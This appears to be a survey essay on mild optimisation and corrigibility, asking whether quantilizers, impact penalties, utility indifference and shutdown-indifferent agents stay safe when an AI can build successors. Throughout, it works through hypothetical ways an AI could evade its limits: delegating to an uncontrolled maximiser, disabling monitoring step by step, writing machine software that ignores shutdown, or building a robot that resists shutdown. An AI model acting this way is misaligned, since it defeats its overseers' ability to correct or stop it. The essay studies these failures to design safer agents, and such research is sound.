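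A worry about superintelligent successors fits the first row fairly well when the task is small. Painting a car in an unusual way could have a terrible side effect but is unlikely to have a wonderful one. Large hidden benefits are more plausible for an AI that advises a government or runs a research programme, and in that case imitation may be the only strategy with a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. A car in a valley earned points for being far to the right, although its real task was to reach the finish quickly. A one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although it was supposed to hop. In a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the designers wanted a high score without that trick. Human players made 901 attempts at the first task and 3,835 at the second for the study, and Carey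 took 380 pinball games from an existing dataset. He then trained neural networks to imitate the fraction q of attempts with the highest misleading scores.

The quantilizers did better than the maximisers, which exploited the faulty scores in all three tasks. On the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger values of q did not improve on it much. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The best result came from the hopping task, but the theory provides a guarantee only for the pinball game.

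Part of the difficulty is that a trained network only approximates the ideal draw. Carey points out that it learns from samples of human behaviour and never has access to the base distribution. The best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. A network could also mistakenly take actions that no person took, which the bound doesn't cover. None of the tasks let an agent build another agent.

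### How hard should a quantilizer try?

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, explain how to choose q. Suppose the score overestimates an action's true value by at most *c* on average under the base distribution. In the worst case, all of this overestimation belongs to the top-scoring fraction q, so the quantilizer will overestimate its choice by at most *c* ÷ q. Designers who can tolerate an overestimate of *r* should therefore set

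q = *c* ÷ *r*

A designer could measure *c* instead of guessing it. People would do some jobs that the AI hadn't trained on, in the usual way, and the designer would compare the AI's predictions with the results. Suppose the average error in this sample is 0.001. Allowing for luck in the sample, the designer might assume that the true average is at most 0.002. If an overestimate of 0.05 is tolerable, q is 0.04. If further tests lower the limit on the error to 0.0002, q can fall to 0.004, so the AI is allowed to optimise harder only as tests show that its goal is more reliable.

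A designer who knows where the errors are can refine this method. An estimate of 0.9999 for a maximiser that nobody has ever built is much less trustworthy than an estimate of 0.98 for a paint job that people have done thousands of times. When reliability drops steeply near the top of the ranking, the best policy can be to discard the options with the very highest scores as well as those with low ones. A pink-car AI with this extra cut-off would never build the maximiser, provided it classed its estimate for one as unreliable.

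A sample of ordinary jobs, however, can't measure the harm from something that happens once in a million jobs. If building a maximiser did as much damage as ruining a million cars, it would add the equivalent of one ruined car to the average error per job. The designer who inspected 1,000 jobs would almost certainly never see it happen, and would set q far too low. Demski and Garrabrant warn more generally that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

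### Two verdicts on successors

The bound applies directly to building a maximiser. If a draw from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of building one and q is 0.01, the agent's chance on each draw is at most one in 10,000. The agent in the table reaches this limit exactly, because the maximiser is at the top of its ranking. Its rule makes building one rare but does not prevent it. The risk adds up across jobs, and after about 7,000 separate draws the agent is more likely than not to have built a maximiser.

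Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote Arbital's entry on mild optimisation, thinks the important idea in quantilizing is that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a ...". He says the same of building a more powerful optimiser. MIRI similarly argues that becoming a maximiser is a good way to reach a satisficer's threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution, the quantilizer will avoid it even though it would increase expected utility.

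Demski and Garrabrant seem to disagree. They expect a quantilizer to have "no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds other agents.

Both verdicts can be true of the same agent. Suppose the base distribution in the table also included two kinds of helper, each built by one person in 10,000. One is a quantilizer with a 0.97 chance of getting the car painted, and the other is a maximiser with a 0.9999 chance. With q = 0.01, the agent builds the maximiser about one time in 100. It never builds the quantilizer, because painting and inspecting the car scores higher and fills the rest of the top 1%. So the agent rarely builds a helper, as Yudkowsky's verdict implies, but when it does, it builds a maximiser, because its rule doesn't favour a successor for being a quantilizer.

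A quantilizer, like a satisficer, is not reflectively stable, but its designers can limit how often it picks a maximiser as its successor. Once it has picked one, there is no such limit on what the maximiser does, because the maximiser doesn't draw its actions from the base distribution.

Yudkowsky also describes a slightly different quantilizer, which may explain his greater optimism. It estimates the possible outcomes if it took no action, and aims for one picked at random from the best 1%. Here the limit applies to whole futures and not just to the agent's next action. If a future under a maximiser's control had a one-in-a-million chance when the agent did nothing, the agent could raise that chance to one in 10,000 at most, whatever steps it took. Building a maximiser that was sure to take control would exceed that limit.

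This version accounts for what a successor does, which partly protects its mildness. But that protection depends on the agent's forecast of the successor's behaviour, and the version limits good outcomes as strictly as bad ones. Yudkowsky notes that if good long-run outcomes are very improbable as things stand, the quantilizer would aim for worse ones.

### Many steps, many draws

People rarely build an AI in a single action. Suppose it takes six steps, such as renting servers, downloading an optimiser, giving it the job, connecting it to the internet, giving it a budget and turning off the monitoring. If a person has a 10% chance of taking each step after completing the earlier ones, they complete all six in one out of a million jobs on average.

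A quantilizer that makes a separate draw at each step, with q = 0.1, can make each step ten times as likely. If continuing scores highest every time, the agent will take each step with certainty and always build the optimiser. No single draw breaks the bound, but the factors multiply:

| Steps drawn separately at q = 0.1 | Largest total factor | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million sequence |
|---|---|---|
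| 1 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | Certain |

Self-modification could happen the same way. People who run software often adjust its settings, so lowering q from 0.1 to 0.05 might be an ordinary action for an AI that imitates them. A series of such adjustments would make the agent effectively a maximiser. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

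The remedy is to quantilize whole policies. A policy specifies what the agent will do at every step, in response to anything it might observe. The agent ranks complete policies, draws one from the top fraction q, and follows it to the end. The factor of 1/q applies once to the entire sequence, so with q = 0.1 the chance that all six steps happen is at most one in 100,000. Carey's simulated tasks also take many steps, and he fits them into his framework by counting a whole policy as a single action.

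The agent doesn't have to plan every step in advance. It can pick its first step at random, giving each option the probability it has among the top-scoring policies, then pick the next step in the same way from the top-scoring policies that begin with that first step. This gives the same distribution as drawing a complete policy at once. But the agent must not re-rank its remaining options partway through and keep only the best tenth, because that would add another factor of 10.

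Quantilizing policies makes the agent much less capable. Suppose a difficult but harmless repair also takes six steps, and a person gets each one right a tenth of the time. Drawing each step separately at q = 0.1 could make the repair certain to succeed. A single draw over whole policies at the same q would raise its chance of success from one in a million to at most one in 100,000. The bound applies equally to sequences that are rare because they are dangerous and sequences that are rare because they are difficult. To make the repair reliable, the designers would have to set q at about 0.000001, and the bound would then no longer rule out building a maximiser if people build one once in a million jobs.

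The same trade-off applies over the agent's whole working life. With q = 0.01, the total factor may not exceed 100. Each time the agent chooses from the better half of its options, the factor doubles. It can do this on six jobs, for a factor of 64, but a seventh would bring the factor to 128. After those six jobs, it has to imitate people exactly. The designers can restart the count for each new job, but then they accept the risk again each time.

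MIRI lists another case that quantilizers handle badly, in which ordinary actions often have very high or very low expected utility. Sending an email a second later might, through a long chain of accidents, change who wins an election. People choose the exact second they send an email more or less at random, so a quantilizer able to predict the consequences could pick from the best 1% of moments without doing anything unusual. Over thousands of emails, this would give it a great deal of influence.

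### Where building optimisers is ordinary work

All of these guarantees depend on the base distribution. House painters hardly ever build strong optimisers, but engineers at an AI company do so for a living. A quantilizer that imitates those engineers has a much weaker limit:

| How often the base distribution builds a strong optimiser | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000,000 jobs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
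| Once in 1,000 jobs | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Once in 100 jobs | 1 in 10 | None |
| Once in 10 jobs | None | None |

The limit disappears once the base rate reaches q. This is a problem for AI research, which developers increasingly give to AI systems and where a strong successor would be easiest to build. The human record may also understate the danger. When engineers start a powerful program, colleagues may review it first and watch it afterwards. A quantilizer could copy the engineers and start the program where nobody does either, and the harm would then be greater than in the recorded cases.

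Checking the base rate takes a lot of data. If nobody builds a maximiser in *n* independent jobs, the designers can be 95% confident only that the base rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. With 3,835 jobs, as many as Carey's hopping demonstrations, the base rate could still be as high as 0.00078, and with q = 0.01 the quantilizer's rate could be as high as 0.078. To be equally confident that the base rate is below one in a million, the designers would need about three million jobs in which nobody builds a maximiser.

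Designers could instead remove the building of strong optimisers from the base distribution. An action with a base probability of zero stays at zero for any q, so the agent would never take this step. Like any such ban, this would depend on recognising strong optimisers, including those that someone builds in six ordinary steps. Editing one's own decision rule is easier to exclude, because people can't do it and so it won't appear in a record of what they do, whereas building a successor will.

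Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. A record of people's work is a reasonable source for a job they have done many times, but no such record exists for a job nobody has done. An agent that only imitates the nearest human behaviour may not be able to do that new job.

### Learning what to trust

Abram Demski later explored whether an AI could learn its own trusted distribution, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020). His scheme produces question-answering AI systems. Besides its users' questions, each system can answer which distribution of systems is safe to draw its successors from and how to score the systems in that distribution.

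People supply an initial distribution and scoring method, which a quantilizer uses to produce a new distribution of systems. Two systems are then drawn from it independently. One provides a safe distribution and the other a scoring method for the next round of quantilizing. This repeats until another round makes no difference. No system scores itself, so another, independently drawn system has a chance to catch its mistakes. The first round takes human feedback literally, and later systems are supposed to interpret it with more understanding.

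Here, the sole purpose of the process is to build successors, so the risk from each round is crucial. If the trusted distribution has a probability *c* of catastrophe, a draw from its top fraction *q* has a probability of at most *c* ÷ *q*. Demski observes that this bound weakens with each round until there is none. With *c* at one in a million and *q* = 0.1, a naive calculation shows the bound reaching 1 after six rounds, just as it did after six separate steps.

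He thinks the total risk might stay small if each round makes the systems much better at recognising catastrophes, because the risk per round would then shrink quickly. For example, if the first round had a risk of 0.0001 and each later round had half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 0.0002. But he doesn't know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

A poor scoring method in one round selects poor systems, which supply worse distributions and scoring methods to the next. Demski worries that there may be many coherent but wrong sets of values that such a process could settle on. Suppose one system in a million under the initial distribution is both capable and good, and three in a million are equally capable but disastrous. Finding a capable system requires a q of a few in a million, but most of the systems in that top fraction will be disastrous, so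 a random choice among them will probably be too.

In a comment on the proposal, Demski suggests drawing only systems that are close to the current one. Disastrous systems could then be common overall, as long as they were rare near a good one. Defining "close" is difficult. A small change to a system's code might reverse its values, so he would compare the systems' answers instead. But a system could give nearly the same answers and still favour a successor with reversed values, so the comparison would also have to cover its successors, their successors, and so on. He would stop the process whenever it could not find a clear improvement, and perhaps require each new system to have half the previous system's risk of catastrophe.

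This design comes closer than an ordinary quantilizer to valuing its own restraint, because each system has to approve of how its successor chooses as well as what it achieves. But the approval is only as reliable as the system's judgement, and Demski warns that one bad estimate of risk in the chain could itself be a catastrophe. By the end of the proposal, he suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

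### Penalties for straying

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a method that resembles quantilization. They reward the model for high-scoring answers but subtract a penalty for diverging from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The reference model corresponds to a quantilizer's base distribution.

A simpler method, which comes closer to the quantilizer's guarantee, is to draw *N* answers from the reference model and use the one with the highest score. A harmful answer can be chosen only if it is among the *N*, so it is at most *N* times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. Taking the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit as quantilizing with q = 0.01. The limits also multiply in the same way if the developer repeats the selection at every step of a long task.

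The usual penalty instead applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(P(a) ÷ D(a)) over the trained model's own choices, where P(a) and D(a) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference choose a. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of at most ln 10, or about 2.30. A model that built a maximiser one time in five, and otherwise behaved exactly like a reference that does so once in a million times, would have a divergence of about 2.26. This model would meet the same limit of ln 10 but build a maximiser at least 20,000 times as often as the quantilizer.

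The penalty's protection depends on the size of the rewards. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × exp(U(a) ÷ β), where U(a) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and the four options in the first table, the chance of building a maximiser only doubles, from one in a million to about two in a million, because the maximiser scores only slightly higher than the other options. If instead every pink car counted and a maximiser would produce five of them, the exponential term would outweigh the penalty and the model would build the maximiser almost every time. A quantilizer would behave the same in both cases, because it uses only the order of the scores.

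Carey criticises a related family of methods, which choose the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. When actions are continuous, any exact action has zero probability under the base distribution, so choosing one with certainty removes every limit on the hidden harm. A language model that still draws its answers at random avoids this extreme case, but only while the penalty keeps it random.

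Developers can also weaken the penalty by using each newly trained model as the reference for the next round, because each round then penalises only departures from the latest model. In the pink-car example with β = 0.1, one round only makes the AI about twice as likely to build a maximiser, but after about 55 rounds it would choose to build one more than half the time.

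## An agent with added limits on effort, impact or resistance to shutdown

A designer could also keep the agent's way of choosing actions and add a limit on how hard it works, how much power it gains or what it does about its off switch. Such limits are easiest to state for the agent's own conduct. A successor is a separate program, so a limit applies to it only if the designer extends the limit to whatever the agent builds.

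### Effort that someone else makes

Suppose the pink-car AI may use at most ten hours of computing on the job. It could copy a maximiser from the internet and give it the job in six minutes. The AI would stay within its limit, but no limit would apply to the maximiser. An energy penalty that leaves out helpers has the same problem.

Penalising time instead of capping it can give the AI more reason to set up a maximiser. Suppose a pink car is worth 1 and each hour subtracts 0.001. The AI can paint, inspect and touch up the car itself in eight hours, with a 0.98 chance of success. Or it can spend six minutes setting up a maximiser that has a 0.9999 chance of finishing the car within an hour of the start. The maximiser might then stop, or it might guard the car until 1,000 hours have passed. The table shows the AI's expected utility, depending on which hours the designers penalise.

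| Hours that the designers charge for | AI does the job itself | Maximiser that stops when the car is finished | Maximiser that stays on guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own working hours | 0.972 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| All hours until the car is finished | 0.972 | 0.9989 | 0.9989 |
| All hours until everything the AI set up has stopped | 0.972 | 0.9989 | −0.0001 |

With no penalty, the maximiser is ahead by 0.0199. A penalty on the AI's own hours increases that lead to 0.0278, because delegating saves the AI nearly eight hours. A penalty that runs until everything has stopped rules out the guard, but the AI still prefers a maximiser that works for an hour and then stops, and a strong optimiser could do a lot of damage in that hour.

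In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong says that an AI could achieve many goals by creating a powerful helper that takes over its surroundings. This also tends to get around restrictions on the AI, such as a fixed budget of usable energy or an order to stay in one place. For example, designers might require that the AI would have little influence on the world if it stopped running. The AI could comply by building a powerful helper that undoes its own work if the AI ever stops. If the definition of a helper is imperfect, he adds, the AI can simply create one that falls slightly outside it.

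### Successors of equal mildness

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes judging a plan by the mildness of what it creates as well as by the effort it takes. Building a second AI that optimises hard would not meet a given standard of mildness, even if it took the first AI very little effort, but building one that itself meets that standard could. He would also count the optimising power of "daemons", which are optimising processes that the AI deliberately creates or knowingly allows to arise, in itself or in its surroundings.

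To apply this criterion, the AI needs a way to measure optimisation, and Yudkowsky has no definition of what should count. If a thermostat's control of the temperature counts as added optimisation, a mild AI couldn't install one in the room where the paint dries. If it doesn't count, the AI could then build a controller that also orders paint when stocks are low, then one that also bids for cheap electricity, then one that also hires guards. Each device does only a little more than the last, so it isn't obvious which should be the first to count as added optimisation.

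The measure would also have to apply to all the helpers combined. A thousand θ-mild helpers working together might achieve what one strong optimiser could, though each would pass the test by itself. Small errors could also build up over generations. If each AI in a chain builds a successor that optimises 1% harder than it does, but judges the two to be equal, the 232nd successor will optimise ten times as hard as the original.

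Still, the criterion addresses the right question. An AI that applied it correctly would reject the maximiser in every row of the table, including the one that stops after an hour.

### A penalty on gaining power

Turner and his colleagues designed an impact penalty called attainable utility preservation. As Turner explained on the podcast AXRP (2021), the designers start with a partial goal, such as "make me widgets", that leaves out any mention of breaking things or interfering with others. They then subtract a penalty for how much the agent changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, the penalty is

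Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where the sum runs over the other goals. Qᵢ is how much of goal *i* the agent could expect to achieve if it took the given action now and pursued that goal as well as it could afterwards.

The penalty relies on power being useful for many purposes. If the pink-car AI seized a power station, it would become much better at baking bread, printing leaflets and mining copper, so it would receive a large penalty even though none of these tasks is its goal. Painting one car would hardly change its ability to do them.

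Armstrong found a loophole and first described it in *Appendix*, a post about how a helper could become powerful. In his example, a robot in a long corridor gets a reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. A robot that reaches one can go anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The penalty uses a single extra goal, standing on a red button that can be reached only by teleporting.

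Suppose standing on the red button is worth 1, and each turn of delay multiplies this by 0.9. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third move to teleport, so its ability to achieve the extra goal is 0.9³, or 0.729. Moving a step closer would raise this to 0.81, for a penalty of 0.081, while moving a step further away would lower it to 0.656, for a penalty of 0.073. If the designers give the penalty enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without becoming powerful.

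Now suppose there are parts for a second robot within reach. The first robot can assemble them without moving closer to a teleporter or further from one, so its own ability stays at 0.729 and it incurs no penalty. It then stands still for ever, which also incurs no penalty because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing. Meanwhile, the helper walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. If walking there would take the first robot at least three turns longer than building the helper, it prefers to build the helper.

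The loophole exists because the penalty measures the first robot's power by what that robot could do if it switched to pursuing the red button, but treats the helper's behaviour as fixed. The helper's power therefore doesn't count.

### Helpers that don't take orders

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong shows that if the first robot could command the helper, the helper's power would count as the robot's own, because the robot could reach the red button by shouting an order. To avoid a penalty for gaining power, the robot needs a helper that won't obey it. A measure meant to keep an AI weak therefore gives it a reason to release a strong successor that nobody controls.

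The designers could compare the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing from the start, which makes standing still less useful. The helper then has to avoid changing the first robot's ability to achieve the extra goal. But this restriction is weaker than the original one, because the helper can itself become as able to achieve that goal as it likes, provided it doesn't use the ability.

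An AI can exploit the same weakness without a helper. The penalty depends on what the AI could do in future, so the AI can lower it by restricting its future actions. In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot has to avoid a short corridor because it leads close to a red button. If the robot disables its ability to turn while walking, it can take the corridor, since it could no longer turn towards the button. The pink-car AI could alter itself so that it could use electricity only for painting cars, and then seize the power station. Its ability to bake bread would stay low, so its measured power would too.

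Armstrong found that penalties for *losing* power work better. If the robot gave its own legs to an independent helper, it could no longer reach the red button and would be penalised for that. Penalising the robot for either gaining or losing power therefore restricts it more. But he thinks a clever agent could usually avoid both penalties if it had a helper that it could command in some ways but not others, just as someone can carry very little cash and still have a bank card.

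In a comment on the first post, Turner called this problem the main remaining challenge in measuring impact, because the agent can make its measured power differ from its actual power. But he expected that researchers could define an agent's own power cleanly, since the problem came from a design choice and not from the difficulty of specifying human values.

Another commenter doubted that a simple measure could work, because the penalty treats people and helpers alike. If designers removed the comparison with doing nothing, the agent would have a reason to stop people from getting better at the extra goals. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else, and concluded that designers would have to build in details of the agent's surroundings. Turner replied that simple measures already worked in complex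 environments and that responsibility was irrelevant. His evidence applies to helpers only if the agents in those environments could build them.

One fix would be to include the AI's own goal among the goals the penalty covers. A helper that was sure to paint the car would then incur a penalty, because it would make the AI better able to achieve its goal. But any progress on painting the car would also have that effect, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the helper might also prevent the AI from painting the car.

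### Passing on the off switch

Work on shutdown states the problem of successors most explicitly. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate them, and it should repair safety measures that break. It must also preserve their ability to shut it down as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

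They reject the obvious approach of penalising the AI for building agents without off switches, because an AI that had something to gain from such an agent would search for one that the penalty's wording didn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. A good design would give the AI no reason to search for such an agent.

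Unlike a shutdown-seeking AI, a corrigible one shouldn't try to get its button pressed either. *Corrigibility* tests a method called utility indifference, based on an idea of Armstrong's, which tries to make the AI indifferent to the button. The AI takes an action *a*, sees whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N and a second one, U_S, that rewards shutting down. Its overall utility is

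U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where the correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the AI the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. Once somebody has pressed the button, f(a) is fixed, so the AI maximises U_S by shutting down. Before that, the AI expects the same value whether or not somebody presses the button, so it won't give up any value to make a press more or less likely.

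But the correction also removes the AI's reason to build successors that shut down. In the paper's example, an AI writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines stop when somebody presses the button takes a little extra work, which lowers the AI's normal utility by 0.001.

| Software for the machines | Normal utility if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if somebody presses | Correction f | Total if somebody presses |
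|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the machines | 0.979 | 1 | −0.021 | 0.979 |
| Ignores the button | 0.980 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

The AI writes software that ignores the button, because this is worth 0.001 more whether or not anyone presses it. If the designers multiplied the reward for stopping the machines by a million, the correction would cancel the increase too. Soares and colleagues prove in general that no benefit to shutdown, however large, will make the AI accept even the smallest cost to its normal goal. The AI itself would shut down when asked but leave its machines running. If the two kinds of software were equally convenient, its rule would permit either.

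The same formula gives the AI a reason to build devices that press its own button. Suppose the AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected value from just watching is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value given no press is then 10, and the correction gives the AI the same amount when the arm presses the button. The AI therefore prefers to build the arm, although the arm does not make heads more likely.

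Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version of the method avoids the failure with the machines, but makes the AI act as if it had false beliefs and so take bad gambles. They also warn against requiring an AI to prioritise passing on its shutdown behaviour above everything else. It might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down, much as a capped-utility maximiser keeps checking its paint. They end without a solution, and say it is unclear how much time and effort an AI should spend on keeping its successors obedient.

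### No preference about how long to run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training an AI to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is one possible life of the AI, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The AI might prefer a two-step life with more paperclips to a two-step life with fewer, but it would have no preference between a one-step life and a two-step life, however many paperclips each contained.

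This differs from valuing the two lives equally. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of utilities can represent this, because pistachio's utility would have to equal two different numbers. Thornley argues that an AI with such gaps in its preferences will never give up anything to change how long it is likely to run, provided it also meets some conditions that any competent agent would meet.

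In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can spend some of its resources on resisting shutdown. It gives up one paperclip by doing so, but becomes much more likely to get a second step of work.

| Choice | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two | Chance of running for two | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
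| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

A maximiser would resist shutdown, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's AI ignores how likely it is to run for each length of time and compares only runs of equal length. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the AI allows it. To train this behaviour, Thornley suggests giving an AI less reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and reports that this worked in simple agents that learn by trial and error.

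Thornley says less about successors. He acknowledges a concern that the AI might build new agents that resist shutdown, but replies that an AI can copy itself perfectly, and the copies would have the same gaps in their preferences. To make a capable agent without those gaps, it would probably have to set up a training process, and would then face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. People could also watch for this more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

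This is a good argument about copies, but an AI may not need to train a successor if it can use other developers' systems. The AI won't pay extra for a helper that resists shutdown, but it also has no reason to pay extra for one that allows shutdown. If the cheapest helper that makes enough paperclips happens to be a maximiser with no off switch, the AI will choose it. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which the AI happens to build a factory on top of its shutdown button, and suggests having several independent ways to shut the AI down, but these wouldn't shut down a separate helper.

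### A robot that resists on the AI's behalf

A second worry is that the AI might lose the gaps in its preferences. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes how an AI could manipulate its shutdown button without changing the overall chance of shutdown. Suppose that leaving the button alone gives a 40% chance of a bad paint job, a 20% chance of a good one and a 40% chance of shutdown. The AI could press the button in half of the cases heading for a bad job. It could also block the button in half of the cases heading for shutdown, and do a good job in those cases instead. The chances would then be 20% for a bad job, 40% for a good one and 40% for shutdown. The AI would prefer this, but people would no longer decide when to shut it down.

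Thornley replied in the discussion that this process can create a preference where the AI had none but can't reverse one it already has. Since the AI already prefers allowing shutdown to giving something up to resist it, it would keep that preference. He also argues that an AI can keep gaps in its preferences without being exploited if it makes a plan and sticks to it, so Omohundro's reasons for becoming a maximiser wouldn't apply.

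His paper nevertheless contains a case in which the AI does better by building something that resists shutdown for it. The AI earns money for its user and will have made $2 after two steps. There is a 50% chance of bad news, in which case it runs for a third step but earns nothing more. If the news is good, it could earn another $3 on the third step, but people will probably shut it down first. Before it hears the news, the AI can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good. The robot raises the chance of earning the extra $3 from 10% to 40%.

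| Choice | Average earnings if shut down before the third step | Average earnings if it runs for the third step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
| Robot that costs nothing | $2 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot that costs $1 | $1 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

If the AI gives both lengths equal weight, it chooses the option with the highest sum, so it builds the free robot and rejects the one that costs $1. The break-even price is about 42 cents. The robot looks valuable because it lets more of the lucky cases last all three steps, which raises the average for three-step lives.

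Thornley doesn't expect this to cause much trouble. The AI has to commit before the news arrives, since afterwards it would refuse to pay for resistance, and people can make such commitments expensive. The AI also won't pay to hide what it is doing, so it will probably build the robot openly, and people can shut the AI down when they notice. These replies are reasonable while building a robot is difficult. But a more capable AI could build one for less money, just as it could protect a car in less time, and the cost might fall below 42 cents. If people noticed only after the robot was finished, they would also have to deal with a machine designed to resist them.

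The AI may have a similar reason to rewrite itself. It can favour a commitment that its later self would reject, as Sally does before the coin toss in the game show. Thornley accepts that this could lead the AI to change its preferences and then resist shutdown. He expects such changes to be difficult, use up resources and be easy to spot. He also thinks the AI would do nearly as well by arranging to shut itself down after any news except the very best.

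Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes the AI reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 legally, with a 1% risk of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% risk. If it isn't shut down early, it earns another $100. Stealing earns $1 more whether or not the AI is shut down early, so it steals, although this lowers its expected earnings from $100 to $3. Thornley answers that people can shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. But retraining it would not change any independent helpers it had already released.

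Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to shutdown impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make AI systems perform worse. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely dangerous resistance is, and he thinks the existing arguments that it is likely need much more support. An AI that also cared about human welfare might not resist shutdown if continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. Unlike Thornley's AI, it would also have a reason not to build a successor that resisted.

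### Algorithms that can't change

Designers could instead try to make it impossible for the AI to build a strong successor. Arbital describes the conditions under which a satisficer would reliably stay mild. The satisficer would do all its thinking locally, using fixed and known algorithms that satisfice and definitely don't maximise. Any computing devices it built in its surroundings, and any conditional steps in its plans, would be no more complex than a pocket calculator. Its rule might still permit building a maximiser, but the AI would have no means of doing so.

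Keeping an AI's algorithms fixed takes more than leaving out a command for rewriting them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent in the real world is a physical system whose parts can be modified. A robot that can use a screwdriver might open its own case, and a program with network access might reach the computer that stores its code. The designers would have to protect the hardware and also limit what the AI asks of people, since it could obey a ban on writing programs and still hire a programmer to write one.

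How much ability the AI loses depends on the job. Painting a car takes a known series of steps, and an AI might need nothing more complicated than a timer for the drying paint. But Demski and Garrabrant consider goals that require a system to learn for itself and work out many things its designers don't know. A fixed learning procedure can produce a network whose workings nobody understands, so requiring *known* algorithms would exclude much of modern machine learning. The AI also couldn't write software, train a model or hand part of its work to another AI. On the building site in Soares and colleagues' example, people would have to write the machines' software.

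## An agent with loose or inconsistent goals

Many AI systems have no clear decision rule whose permitted actions we could check. Suppose the pink-car AI learned its job from a mixture of examples and rewards. It usually tries to make the car pink but sometimes seems to forget. One day it pays £50 for better paint, and the next it refuses the same paint at £20. No cap, threshold or range describes this agent, and it is mild only because it pursues its goal unreliably.

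An agent with loose or inconsistent goals could come to pursue one goal consistently and lose its mildness. Its goals could also stay loose, or change in no particular direction.

### A loss on every round

The usual reason to expect an agent's goals to become more consistent is that inconsistent agents waste things they value. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by a research group that studies the future of AI, describes an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose it will pay 10p for any swap it prefers. Starting with an apple, it pays 10p to swap it for a quince, 10p to swap the quince for a pear, and 10p to swap the pear for an apple. Each round costs 30p and leaves the agent with the fruit it started with. If apples cost 30p each, the agent could have spent that money on another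 apple, which it wants.

Omohundro's driver wastes money in the same way by circling between three cities. Arguments for maximising expected utility that are based on such losses are called coherence arguments.

The agent can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it comes to prefer apples to quinces, apples become its favourite. Reversing one of the other two would make pears or quinces the favourite instead. Any of these changes would end the losses, so wanting to avoid losses doesn't determine what the agent will end up maximising.

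The agent might also never repair the inconsistency. AI Impacts lists four conditions for an agent to change by itself. It has to notice the inconsistency, which may be hard if its preferences are scattered through a neural network. The likely loss has to be large enough to deserve attention. The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to change, when it could instead conclude that paying 30p must be fine because every swap was an improvement. It also has to be able to alter its own preferences. An agent that meets a fruit trader once a year loses 30p a year, which is too little to justify an hour of self-examination, but one that makes a million swaps a day loses £100,000 a day and has a strong reason to look for the cause.

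### Coherence as a force

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats coherence as a pressure that makes some changes more likely than others. The pressure can act in three ways: an agent may reform its own preferences, its makers may correct them or select more consistent systems, and consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. She mainly discusses the first and expects the others to be similar.

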